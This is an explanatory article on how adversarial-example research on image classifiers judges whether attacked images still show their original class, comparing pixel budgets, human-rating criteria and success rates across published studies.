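# How researchers judge whether an adversarial image still shows its original class

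## Why fooling the classifier is only half of success

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and names what the picture shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes. It computes a number between 0 and 1 for each class, with the numbers adding up to 1, and returns the class with the largest number. The list can be short, like the ten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten numerals, or long, like the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

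An adversarial example is an input made or chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to a picture that most increased a network's error, and found that a change people could hardly see was enough to fool the network. The same altered picture could also fool a second network trained on different images, which researchers call transferability. In a typical illustration, also used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network correctly identifies a panda in a photograph but misidentifies it in a copy that looks identical to people.

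Attacks differ in which wrong answers count as success. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a cat picture. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier answers anything other than "cat", while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives one particular wrong answer, called the target class, such as "dog". On ImageNet, any of 999 wrong answers counts as success for an untargeted attack.

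### Two conditions, and a zebra

All of this describes the classifier's side. The other side is what people see. Write x for the original image, x′ for the attacked one, f(x′) for the classifier's answer and h(x′) for the class that most people would give. An attack that claims to preserve the label then has to meet two conditions:

1. f(x′) ≠ h(x′): the classifier disagrees with people about the attacked image.
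2. h(x′) = h(x): people still give the attacked image its original class.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing attacked images on human raters, includes both conditions in its formal definition, as "attack success" and "semantic preservation". It also requires that people not rate the image as more modified than real images, which is stricter than requiring it to keep its class. The classifier must label the starting image correctly before the attack, since otherwise an attacker could claim success without changing anything. The starting image must also have exactly one correct label. If a photograph shows a dog with a tennis ball, changing the classifier's answer from "dog" to "tennis ball" doesn't count as fooling it, because both answers are correct.

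Suppose a targeted attack with the target class "zebra" changes a picture of a dog so heavily that it shows a convincing zebra, and the classifier outputs "zebra". The classifier is right, but the evaluation script does not have h(x′), because no person has looked at the new image. It compares the output with the original image's stored label, "dog", and so records a successful attack and a failure of the model.

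*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates three definitions of an adversarial example. "Prediction change" requires the classifier's answer on the attacked image to differ from its answer on the original. "Corrupted instance" requires it to differ from the original image's true class, and "error region" requires it to differ from the attacked image's true class. The convincing zebra is an adversarial example under the first two definitions but not the third. However, stored labels are not enough to apply the error-region definition. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that attacked images usually come without labels, and uses the corrupted-instance definition for its own measurements.

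Even with human labels for the adversarial image, fooling the classifier would not be enough. Suppose the attack turns a dog into a convincing horse and the classifier answers "zebra". The classifier has made a real error, which may well interest someone studying it, but the attack has still failed because the image no longer shows a dog.

### The pixel budget as a substitute for people

For most of the field's early history, researchers kept the change to an image so small that the image seemed obviously to still show its original class, and they did not ask people to check.

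Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2018) explain in *Structure-Preserving Transformation* that an attacker needs an image whose true class differs from the classifier's answer, but nobody knows the true class of a new image until a person has labelled it. Attackers therefore start from a labelled image and change it so little that the new image can keep the label. On their account, the small change is a convenience and not part of what makes an example adversarial. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had acknowledged in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, when they trained networks on attacked images, they used a rule that copies labels from nearby points in place of a human labeller. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, later called this "label propagation" and recalled that the small-change setting began as a toy problem, chosen because it would be easy to evaluate.

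"Close" needs a number, and the usual choice is a norm, a measure of the total size of a change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three in common use. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change at every pixel value, add up the squares, take the root. It stays low when many pixels change by a tiny amount each. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value, with no limit on how many values change. A norm-bounded attack must keep its chosen norm under a fixed budget ε, which for L∞ means

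$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

where i runs over all the pixel values in the image.

When ε is very small, it is hard to fault the argument that the image keeps its original class. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that ordinary digital images store 8 bits per pixel value, so any change smaller than one of those steps is lost, and a classifier should give the same output with or without it. Their best-known demonstration used an ε of 0.007, about one such step, and changed the classification made by GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time. But they also used an ε of 0.25 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the change was a quarter of the whole range and plainly visible. They justified this larger ε by saying that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and that people can read the altered digits without trouble. People probably can, but Goodfellow and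 colleagues relied on their own impression and did not measure it.

Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier work suggesting that norms approximate human perception reasonably well, but conceded that no distance measures it perfectly. This matters little when the perturbation budget is small. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) describe a proximity assumption, under which small changes almost never alter an image's true class. If the classifier is also accurate, the prediction-change, corrupted-instance and error-region criteria nearly coincide, so it hardly matters which one a script computes. The assumption fails when the budget is large enough to include images of other classes.

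A budget also excludes many images that people would label without hesitation. For most photographs, a sideways shift of one pixel is a large change under every norm, yet almost nobody would notice it. Gilmer and colleagues tested this point on the strongest MNIST defence then available, a network trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. They altered the background pixels freely but left each digit and a thin margin around it unchanged. The digits stayed readable, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also describe attackers who have no reason to keep to a budget, such as people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. These streamers can crop the picture or point a camera at a television, because viewers will accept either as long as they can follow the fight.

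### Song and colleagues drop the budget

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) removed the limit on how much an attacker can change an image and introduced unrestricted adversarial examples as a threat in their own right. (A contest launched the same year used the same name.) The paper's motivating example is a stop sign. An attacker limited to small changes can add stickers to an existing sign, but without that limit the attacker can manufacture a new one in a different font or a smaller size, provided people still read it as a stop sign.

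They formally define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that looks realistic to people but that the classifier labels differently than people do. The definition doesn't refer to an original image. To make such images, they trained a generative adversarial network, a model that turns a string of random numbers (the latent code) and a requested class into a picture. They then searched for codes whose pictures the classifier got wrong, keeping each code near its random starting point so that the results would vary. In some experiments, the search also rewarded pictures that a second classifier still assigned to the requested class. On MNIST, they set the weight of that reward to zero and relied on the generator alone to keep a requested 3 looking like a 3.

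Song and colleagues had no nearby labelled image whose label they could reuse, so they asked people to label each image. They showed every image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker chose one of the classes or "N/A", which was for images that looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. The majority vote became the true label. To check the procedure, they ran ordinary MNIST digits through it, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels. They also deliberately chose easy tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers, and celebrity faces sorted into female and male.

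An image counted as a success only if the workers' vote matched the class requested from the generator and the classifier chose a different class. The requested class therefore served as the original class. This test is stricter than the paper's own definition of an adversarial image. If the generator was asked for a 0, the workers saw a 6 and the classifier answered 7, the image met the definition but still counted as a failure.

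The first experiment attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no change within a given budget can alter the classifier's answer on certain images. For an L∞ budget of 0.1, the proofs capped the success rate of any norm-bounded attack at 35.0% for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. Song and colleagues produced 1,000 images per digit for each classifier, all misclassified by construction, and the workers confirmed the requested digit in 86.6% and 88.8% of cases, respectively. As Song and colleagues say, the proofs remain valid because they never covered such images.

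Agreement was far below average for the digit 1. Workers agreed that an image showed the requested 1 only 48.3% of the time when the first classifier was attacked and 57.3% when the second was, while no other digit fell below 80%. So around half of the "ones" that fooled the classifier did not look like ones to the workers, and nothing in the classifier's output would have revealed this.

Targeted attacks on networks hardened by adversarial training (training on attacked images) gave similar overall figures of 85.2% on MNIST, 84.2% on house numbers and 91.1% on faces. Before testing whether their MNIST images also fooled other classifiers, the researchers removed the images that the vote had rejected, so the transfer results cover only images that people had accepted.

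They also showed workers a synthetic digit beside a real one and asked them to pick out the synthetic one. Guessing would be right half the time. Workers were right 76.8% and 78.2% of the time for images made against the two certified classifiers, compared with 92.9% and 87.6% for a norm-bounded attack whose perturbation limit was raised until it succeeded about as often. The new images were harder to spot, but workers still picked them out most of the time, including many whose class was never in doubt. An image can therefore keep its original class without passing for a real one.

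### Recolouring and regenerating

Most later unrestricted attacks went back to starting from an existing picture. Two families supply most of the human studies.

Colour attacks change an image's colours but keep its shapes. The simplest, SemanticAdv (Hosseini and Poovendran), shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image but not its brightness. *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) recolours chosen regions within ranges that people accept as natural. cAdv feeds misleading colour hints to a network that colourises pictures. *Natural Color Fool* (NCF; Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives each region a set of colours taken from real photographs of the same kind of thing, then adjusts them to raise the classifier's error.

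Diffusion attacks use the models behind current image generators, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise. DiffAttack and ACA convert the original picture into such a model's internal code, alter the code and decode the result. AdvPP, also known as ProbAttack, fits a diffusion model around the original picture and steers its samples towards the target class. *AdvDiff* (2023) generates a new picture and steers it towards the target class. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) optimises a change to the code in Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, with a soft limit on how much the pixels change. *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) makes a new picture of the same individual object, such as a particular corgi in a new pose and setting.

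Any of these attacks can make the original object unrecognisable, though in different ways. Recolouring a dog leaves its outline in place. Changing the input code of an image generator doesn't fix the outline in this way, and *AdvDiff* warns that with older generative adversarial networks the result can be a picture of something else entirely. However, recolouring is bad at making a classifier choose a particular wrong class. Zhang and colleagues ran 780 targeted attempts per method against ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier. NCF, a recolouring method, reached the target class in 1.15% of them, compared with 84.23% for DiffAttack.

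### Three rates

Percentages like the last two are attack success rates (ASRs). An ASR is the share of attempts in which the classifier gives the wrong answer, or the target class if the attack is targeted, regardless of what people see in the image. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a medical imaging study, defines its success rate this way and treats unchanged human perception as a separate requirement.

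Even as a measure of how often an attack fools the classifier, the attack success rate (ASR) needs a baseline. Yuan and colleagues report that their nine classifiers got between 5.8% and 19.2% of the unmodified images wrong, so an attack that changed nothing would have had that success rate. Fazlija and colleagues require counting only images that the classifier originally got right, which removes the problem.

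The pass rate is the share of images that meet a stated human criterion, such as a majority of viewers still naming the original class. The joint success rate is the share of all attempts that both fool the classifier and meet that criterion, and it is the figure needed to support a claim of label preservation.

Suppose an attack makes 1,000 attempts, 900 fool the classifier, and people still see the original class in 600 of those 900. The attack success rate (ASR) is 90%, the pass rate among the fooling images is 67%, and the joint success rate is 60%. The joint rate equals the product of the other two only because people judged exactly the images that fooled the classifier. Song and colleagues report pass rates of this kind, 86.6% and 88.8%. The pseudocode for their targeted attack restarts from a new random code until the classifier gives the target class, so failed searches are not counted.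 If any searches failed, the joint rate over all searches must be lower than the pass rate.

If people instead judge every attacked image, whether or not it fooled the classifier, the two rates no longer determine the joint rate. An ASR of 90% and a pass rate of 70% on the same images are compatible with any joint rate from 60% to 70%. With rates of 60% and 50%, the joint rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. It is more likely to be near the low end if the images that fool the classifier tend to be the ones that people no longer recognise.

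## The criteria, from "still recognisable" to "looks untouched"

A pass rate of 67% means little until one knows what test the images had to pass. Six tests turn up in the literature, not always under separate names. Suppose the original is a photograph of a dog:

1. Meaningful: people can make something out in the attacked image, whether or not it is a dog.
2. Nameable: people can see a dog in it.
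3. Main subject: the picture is chiefly a picture of the dog.
4. No rival: nothing else in the picture belongs to another class on the classifier's list.
5. Same individual: the dog is recognisably the one in the original photograph.
6. Looks unmodified: people do not think that anyone has edited or generated the image.

Some of these tests imply others. If a dog is the main subject, people can name it, and if people can name a dog, the image is meaningful. Recognising the same individual also implies a nameable dog, at least if people recognise the animal itself and not the sofa it is lying on. That gives two chains:

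$$\text{main subject} \Rightarrow \text{nameable} \Rightarrow \text{meaningful}$$

$$\text{same individual} \Rightarrow \text{nameable} \Rightarrow \text{meaningful}$$

No other implications hold between the criteria. The main subject could be a different dog, or the same dog could have shrunk into a corner of the picture. The no-rival and looks-unmodified tests neither imply any other criterion nor follow from one. Even a dog that passes both the nameable and no-rival tests need not be the main subject. If the classifier has no class for trees, a small dog under a large oak passes both, though the oak is the main subject.

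Label preservation means that people would still give the image its original class. This criterion falls between requiring that the original object be nameable and requiring that it be the main subject. If a dog is the only thing in the picture, it only has to be nameable. If the picture also contains a zebra, a person allowed only one label will probably choose the more prominent animal.

### Four outputs from one photograph

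Suppose four attacks start from the same dog photograph. The first produces a dog in garish colours, the second adds a small zebra behind the dog, the third replaces the dog with a natural-looking zebra, and the fourth produces an unreadable blur.

| Output | Meaningful | Nameable | Main subject | No rival | Same individual | Looks unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garish dog | yes | yes | yes | yes | probably | no |
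| Dog with small zebra | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | if well blended |
| Natural-looking zebra | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Unreadable blur | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

An image can look unmodified and still fail other tests, so the tests don't form a single scale from "meaningful" to "looks unmodified". The natural-looking zebra looks untouched but fails label preservation completely. It would get a perfect score in a survey that asked people only whether images looked edited.

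The blur passes the no-rival test only because nothing is visible in it. The garish dog and a well-blended dog with a zebra each pass a test that the other fails, so the tests do not rank those two either. Someone who cares more about realism than about a single clear answer will prefer the dog with the zebra, and someone with the opposite priority will prefer the garish dog.

### A formal definition, and a contest with different priorities

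Fazlija and colleagues combine several of these tests in their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. The attacked image x′ has to meet the two conditions set out earlier, h(x′) = h(x) and f(x′) ≠ h(x′), where h is the label that people give most often. It also has to meet a third. If r(x) and r(x′) are people's average ratings of how modified the real and the attacked images look, then

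$$|r(x') - r(x)| \le \Delta$$

Fazlija and colleagues set the tolerance Δ at 0.2 in their own experiments.

The condition on labels is fairly lenient because the most common label doesn't need a majority. If 95% of people call the original a dog and only 40% call the attacked image a dog, the attacked image still meets the condition as long as no other answer gets more than 40%. The condition on ratings is much harder to meet, but an attacked image doesn't have to be a beautiful photograph, because Fazlija and colleagues compare it with real images from the same source. ImageNet photographs are often old, badly lit and low in resolution, and an attacked image may share those flaws. Comparing images from the same source also lets them apply the definition to drawings or virtual-reality graphics, which nobody would mistake for photographs.

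Under this definition, the garish dog fails because it looks edited, and the natural-looking zebra fails because its most common label has changed. The dog with a small zebra can meet all three conditions if the zebra is well blended and the classifier labels the image "zebra".

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which classifiers tell birds from bicycles and may decline to answer. Attackers may submit any image, and human judges decide whether it is a bird, a bicycle or "ambiguous / not obvious". An attack succeeds only if every judge agrees on one of the two classes and the classifier confidently gives the other. If judges disagree about a bird perched on a bicycle, the image is invalid. A bird in garish colours is valid if they all call it a bird, because they judge only what the image shows, not whether someone edited it.

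Neither criterion is stricter than the other. Fazlija and colleagues can accept an image with a rival class if it doesn't look edited, while Brown and colleagues can accept an image that looks edited if its class is not in dispute.

The contest's test is manageable because there are only two classes. A zebra standing behind the bird would probably cause no trouble, since "zebra" is not a possible answer. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ruling out all but one is much harder, and many ordinary photographs would fail the test even without an attack.

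### When the target class gets into the picture

Some attacks introduce a rival class into the image as a side effect. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) steer an image generator towards pictures that combine features of two classes, using a text prompt that names both, such as "banana and burger". They reason that classifiers often rely on features that merely tend to accompany a class, so a burger with some banana-like features may be classified as "banana". A parameter μ sets how strongly the generator is steered towards the combination.

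At high values of μ, Collins and colleagues saw two kinds of unwanted result. "Dual class" images contain objects of both classes, as in the example of the dog with a zebra. In "flipped class" images, the target class has entirely replaced the original, as in the example of the natural-looking zebra.

The automatic measurements did not reveal the dual-class or flipped-class images. As Collins and colleagues raised μ from 0 to 0.5, the average attack success rate (ASR) over nine classifiers rose from 52.1% to 69.5%, and a common image-quality score also improved. They noticed the problem by looking at the pictures and settled on a μ of 0.2, where their own inspection found neither kind of image.

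The researchers then showed images made at that setting to 22 people, using only 148 easily recognised classes. People reported the original class in 91% of cases, the target class in 7% and neither in 2%. The researchers' own inspection had therefore missed some images that had flipped to the target class. It is unknown how many images showing both classes it also missed, because the three possible answers didn't let people report seeing both. Someone who saw a burger and a banana could reasonably have answered "burger".

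### The carrier: a rival put there on purpose

In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) deliberately add a second object, the carrier. Strong attacks tend to distort the object they should preserve, and the carrier gives them another part of the picture to change.

Jiang and colleagues used 20 particular objects, including several dogs, a teapot and a backpack. They paired each object with 30 ImageNet target classes, making 600 pairs, and built a scene for each pair under three conditions. If the target class is "ambulance", the Non-Target Carrier is a minivan, the Hybrid Carrier is a minivan with some features of an ambulance, and the Target Carrier is an actual ambulance. The image generator often failed to draw the target-class features in the Hybrid Carrier. A typical prompt places the carrier in the distant background, slightly out of focus but with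 visible edges. The team built each scene in three ways, for a total of 5,400 attacked images.

Three people judged every image without knowing how it was made or what the classifier had answered. They chose the "Most relevant option describing the primary subject in the image" from four labels in random order: the original object's category, the target class and two distractors. The majority chose the original object in 5,398 of the 5,400 images, or 99.96%. Individually, the annotators chose it between 99.74% and 99.93% of the time.

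That is very strong evidence for the main-subject test but no evidence either way for the no-rival test, because a person who clearly saw both a dog and an ambulance would still answer "dog". The 1,800 Target Carrier images are supposed to include the ambulance.

People also did not check whether the dog was the same one, although Jiang and colleagues explicitly aim to preserve a particular individual. The four options named categories, so a different dog would have passed. Jiang and colleagues relied on similarity scores computed by software to assess the individual's appearance.

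### Is "ambulance" a wrong answer?

A single-label classifier has to give one answer for a picture that contains a dog and an ambulance. "Ambulance" is correct if the task is to name anything in the picture, but if the task is to name the main subject, the dog, it is a mistake that people almost never made.

Fazlija and colleagues require exactly one correct label only for the original image, which excludes the earlier example of the dog with a tennis ball. A Target Carrier adds a second correct label to the image, so the attack can satisfy the definition as worded and still produce the ambiguity that the requirement was meant to prevent.

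Two features of the experiment strengthen this objection. First, some of the 20 objects, such as a poop emoji, have no ImageNet class, so the classifier has no correct name for the main subject and "ambulance" may be the best answer available. Second, partly for this reason, Jiang and colleagues report top-5 success as well as ordinary top-1 success. An attack has top-5 success if the target class is among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes. A classifier that ranked "dog" first and "ambulance" second would count as fooled by the top-5 measure even though it had described the picture rather well.

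Jiang and colleagues do have a reply to the worry that the carrier alone explains their results. They ran the classifier on each scene before the attack and set aside every image for which the target class was already in the top five. They then recalculated the attack success rate (ASR) on the remaining images. For the Target Carrier condition, the results were:

| How they built the scene | Images with the target not in the top five before the attack | Top-5 ASR on all 600 images | Top-5 ASR on the remaining images |
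|---|---|---|---|
| Paste the object onto a new background, then attack | 450 | 99.67% | 99.56% |
| Repaint the background, then attack | 322 | 99.83% | 99.69% |
| Repaint and attack together | 320 | 90.67% | 82.50% |

The carrier alone often did not put the target class in the top five, but the carrier and attack together nearly always succeeded. The carrier contributed more to those successes than the similar percentages suggest. When Jiang and colleagues repainted and attacked together, 544 of the 600 images succeeded. Just over half of those successes, 280, came from scenes for which the classifier had already listed the target class without any attack. The other 264 came from the remaining 320 images.

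A class can also be absent from the classifier's predictions but present in the picture. If the ambulance is plainly visible, the classifier missed it before the attack and predicted it afterwards, so it is odd to call the new prediction an error.

The target object may be missing from some images. When the generator repeatedly failed to draw a recognisable carrier, Jiang and colleagues kept the best attempt, and in one of their examples a pasted-in cat covers most of the coffee mug meant to be its carrier. If no target object were visible, naming the target class would simply be a mistake. To separate these cases, the annotators would also have had to say whether they could see the target object anywhere.

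Jiang and colleagues also painted the visible carrier white in the pasted scenes and ran the classifier again. Of 575 successful Target Carrier attacks, 314 (54.6%) no longer produced the target class. In the other 261, the classifier still output "ambulance" after the visible ambulance was gone, which looks like a genuine error.

The 314 are harder to interpret. The figure was almost as high for Non-Target Carriers, at 51.0%, and those scenes had no ambulance, so the classifier was probably not just recognising a real one. Painting the carrier white also removes whatever the attack had changed in that part of the image, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

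Non-Target Carriers avoid most of this dispute. A picture of a dog and a minivan contains no ambulance, so "ambulance" is wrong on either view of the classifier's job. However, these images rarely fool other classifiers. Their average top-5 transfer is between 3% and 7%, compared with 34% to 55% for Target Carriers.

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) questions whether an attack has succeeded if the classifier's new answer is a class very similar to the original. In its experiments with images made to fool one model and tested on another, about 70% of the wrong answers were among the top five classes for the unattacked image, and many were plausible confusions. Jiang and colleagues tried to avoid carriers that were too similar to the target, such as one breed of Welsh corgi used as the carrier for the other.

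### The same dog, or any dog

Whether an attack has to preserve the individual animal or object depends on what the attacker claims to preserve. Zhang and colleagues let the user choose the "concept" to preserve, which could be a specific rubber duck, a long-eared corgi puppy with a lighter left cheek, or corgis in general. A picture of a different corgi counts as a success if the concept is corgis in general, but as a failure if it is that puppy.

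Face recognition depends on identifying the individual, and an attack can make a person unrecognisable long before the picture stops looking like a face. *StyleAT* (2026), a paper on defending face recognition, includes a study in which 181 people tried to verify identities from pairs of pictures. They were right about 85% of the time on unaltered pairs. For the two attacks in the study, accuracy fell to 64.8% and 69.8% at the mildest settings shown to participants, and to 33.2% and 47% at the strongest. Presumably nearly all of these pictures still showed a face, so they would have passed a test that checked only the class.

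People verified only 85% of the unaltered pairs, so the rate at which they judge an attacked image to show the same individual needs to be compared with a baseline from unaltered images.

### Grading the same images more than once

Comparing the pass rates of a lenient test and a stricter one on the same images would show how much the choice of criterion matters. A 2021 competition came close to collecting such data. In its final round, which used 5,000 images, staff compared attacked images with their originals, and only images that fooled the classifier could score (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*).

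Five people judged whether the meaning of each image had changed, and the majority decided its semantic score, S_s, which was 1 if the meaning survived and 0 otherwise. Five people also graded its quality on five levels. At the best level the attacked image was "basically consistent" with the original. At the next, people could clearly identify the object. The middle level was for images that looked "so so", the next for objects that people could not recognise at a glance, and the worst for objects that they could barely identify. The average grade became the quality score S_q, with a maximum of 5, and each team's total was

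$$\sum S_s \times \frac{S_q}{5}$$

summed over the images that fooled the classifier.

Multiplying the two scores is sensible when passing one test doesn't imply passing the other. A natural-looking zebra gets nothing because its semantic score is 0. A garish dog keeps its semantic score and loses only some points for quality. The score for the dog with a small zebra is less clear, because the rules demanded "singleness of the semantics", which sounds like a ban on any rival class, but the judges were asked whether the meaning had changed.

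The published results combine the two scores. The winning team averaged 2.85 out of 5 on the images that fooled the classifier, and the runner-up averaged 2.3. An average of 2.85 could mean that every image kept its meaning but looked mediocre, or that 57% of the images were flawless and the other 43% had lost their meaning.

*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives figures for a lenient and a stricter test. Its attack changes either the broad style or the fine random detail of images made by a generative adversarial network. In the lenient test, three online workers chose a label for each of 4,800 images, and the majority vote matched the true class for 99.2% of them. In the stricter test, which had a similar set-up, workers judged whether images were real or fake. They judged 70.8% of the images with altered style and 74.3% of those with altered detail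 to be real.

Most of the drop from 99% to just over 70% comes from the generator rather than the attack. Workers took only 74.7% of the generator's unattacked images to be real, so the attack itself lowered the rate by less than four percentage points.

For the other tests, the comparison has to come from different studies:

| Test | Study | Result for attacked images | Result for unattacked images |
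|---|---|---|---|
| Nameable | *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* | 99.2% | – |
| Nameable | Collins and colleagues | 91% | – |
| Main subject | Jiang and colleagues | 99.96% | – |
| Same individual | *StyleAT*, strongest edits | 33.2% and 47% | about 85% |
| Looks real | *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* | 70.8% and 74.3% | 74.7% |
| Looks unmodified | *Latent Transfer Attack*, on DiffAttack | 57.0% | 91.5% |
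| Looks unmodified | *Latent Transfer Attack*, on its own attack | 19.0% | 91.5% |

These studies used different attacks, pictures and people, so the differences between rows do not measure the effect of the criterion alone. The choice of attack can also have a large effect. In the two rows from *Latent Transfer Attack*, the same eight people answered the same question about both attacks, and they mistook DiffAttack's images for originals three times as often as images from the paper's own method.

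## Does a small pixel change guarantee the same class?

A limit on pixel changes can replace human judges only if every image within that limit keeps its original class. Most published attacks use limits much larger than a single 8-bit step, and a few teams have checked what people see in the resulting images.

### Digits with a few pixels changed

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported one of the first checks of whether a small pixel change preserves an image's class. Its attack on MNIST has an L0 budget: it sets a small number of an image's 784 pixels to full ink. The attack reached its target class in 97.1% of attempts, and the successful images differed from the originals in an average of 32 pixels, or 4.02%.

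The researchers recruited 349 people on Mechanical Turk and asked two questions about each image: is this a digit, and if so, which one?

| Images | Judged to be a digit | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Less than 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% of pixels changed | – | 71% |

When the attack changed fewer than 112 pixels, the 14.29% threshold, people still recognized the digits fairly well, although they failed to name about one in ten, twice the rate for unaltered digits. Recognition also depended on how much each pixel changed. When the attack changed pixels by no more than 70% of the full range, people did about as well as on the originals.

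Nearly all of the attack's successes stayed under the 14.29% threshold, so Papernot and colleagues had reason to say that most of their images remained readable. But 14.29% is not a safe limit for MNIST in general, because the attack chose pixels for their effect on a network and did not try to make a 3 look like a 5 to people.

### The images that fool the best CIFAR-10 model

CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 pixels on each side, in ten classes such as horse, dog and ship. Researchers usually attack these images with an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly under attack.

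Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that correctly classified 73.71% of 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They wanted to know whether people would have done better on the 2,629 images it got wrong.

Three members of the team classified the attacked version of each of those images, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They classified the clean versions afterwards. On average, they got about 64% of the attacked images right. The team reports this as a 25% drop from the clean images, which means they got about 85% of the clean images right if the drop is proportional, or 89% if it is in percentage points. Every rater's accuracy fell by at least 21%.

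Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image that no longer fits its original label "invalid adversarial data". To sort the images, they added GPT-4's classification as a fourth vote. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four votes matched its original label, or if one person chose that label with high confidence. Under this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 (27.7%) were invalid.

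For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The team calls these images deceptive, and found that the attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs that the originals clearly lacked. The other invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object.

The rule favors the attack because one confident rater is enough to make an image valid, even if everyone else saw something different. A majority vote would probably have rejected more images. But the rule counts against the attack when the original photograph was unreadable, since the image is then marked invalid even though the attack did not spoil it. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three raters from the research team is a very small panel.

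### A ceiling near 90%

If some attacked images no longer show their original class, a robust accuracy of 100% is the wrong goal. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated what people would score on the whole test set by assuming that they would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right:

$$\frac{7371 + 0.637 \times 2629}{10000} \approx 90.46\%$$

On this estimate the network is about 17 points short of human performance, rather than 26 points short of perfection.

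The team found a similar limit with a separate method. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, fitted a curve to the results and extrapolated it. The curve levelled off at about 90% robust accuracy, and even reaching human level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips.

I would not read 90.46% as an exact ceiling, however.

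The 90.5% figure is an upper estimate because it assumes that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, though the raters never saw them. The raters also mislabelled 11% to 15% of the clean photographs, which amounts to three or four points on the whole test set. Only about six of the missing 9.5 points can therefore be attributed to the attack.

The ceiling may also differ between networks, because AutoAttack made these images to fool this one specifically. Faint noise that people ignore is often enough to fool a weak network, but fooling a strongly trained one tends to require changes that are also meaningful to people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on strongly trained networks misled people more easily. As networks improve, invalid images could therefore make up a growing share of their recorded failures.

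A network could only beat the ceiling by labeling pictures "horse" when people see a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid images from the benchmark instead. On the remaining 9,273 images, their network scores 79.49% and people's estimated score rises to 96.46%.

Recent networks still score well below both human figures. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences against norm-bounded attacks, lists a 2018 network at 44.04%. In April 2026, the 2024 network from Bartoldson and colleagues still ranked first. MeanSparse, a modified version of that network, scored 75.28% against AutoAttack and 73.10% against the strongest known attack.

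Two results from outside that list are slightly higher. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a different type of network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% for the network from Bartoldson and colleagues with a new final stage attached. Wang used a different attack procedure, under which the unmodified network scores 74.1%, so the gain of 2.3 points is more informative than the 76.4% score.

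*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) provides a little more evidence that changes of 8/255 can affect what people see. Fort describes showing a lecture audience two attacked pictures with a short list of classes to choose from. Most of the audience took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the classifier had. Two pictures and a restricted list of answers don't establish how common this is.

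Fort also found a simpler problem with another team's pixel budget. The team's attack started each round from its previous output, so changes that should have stayed within 8/255 added up to as much as 160/255. The team confirmed the mistake.

### When the class changes but the answer does not

Suppose someone turns an image of a 3 into a 5 while staying within the allowed pixel change, and the classifier still outputs "3". The classifier is now wrong, but the evaluation script counts the output as correct because it matches the stored label.

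Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such an image an invariance adversarial example. In the notation used earlier, it satisfies

$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad h(x') \ne h(x), \qquad \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$$

People must also be able to give the new image some class, so an unreadable blur does not qualify.

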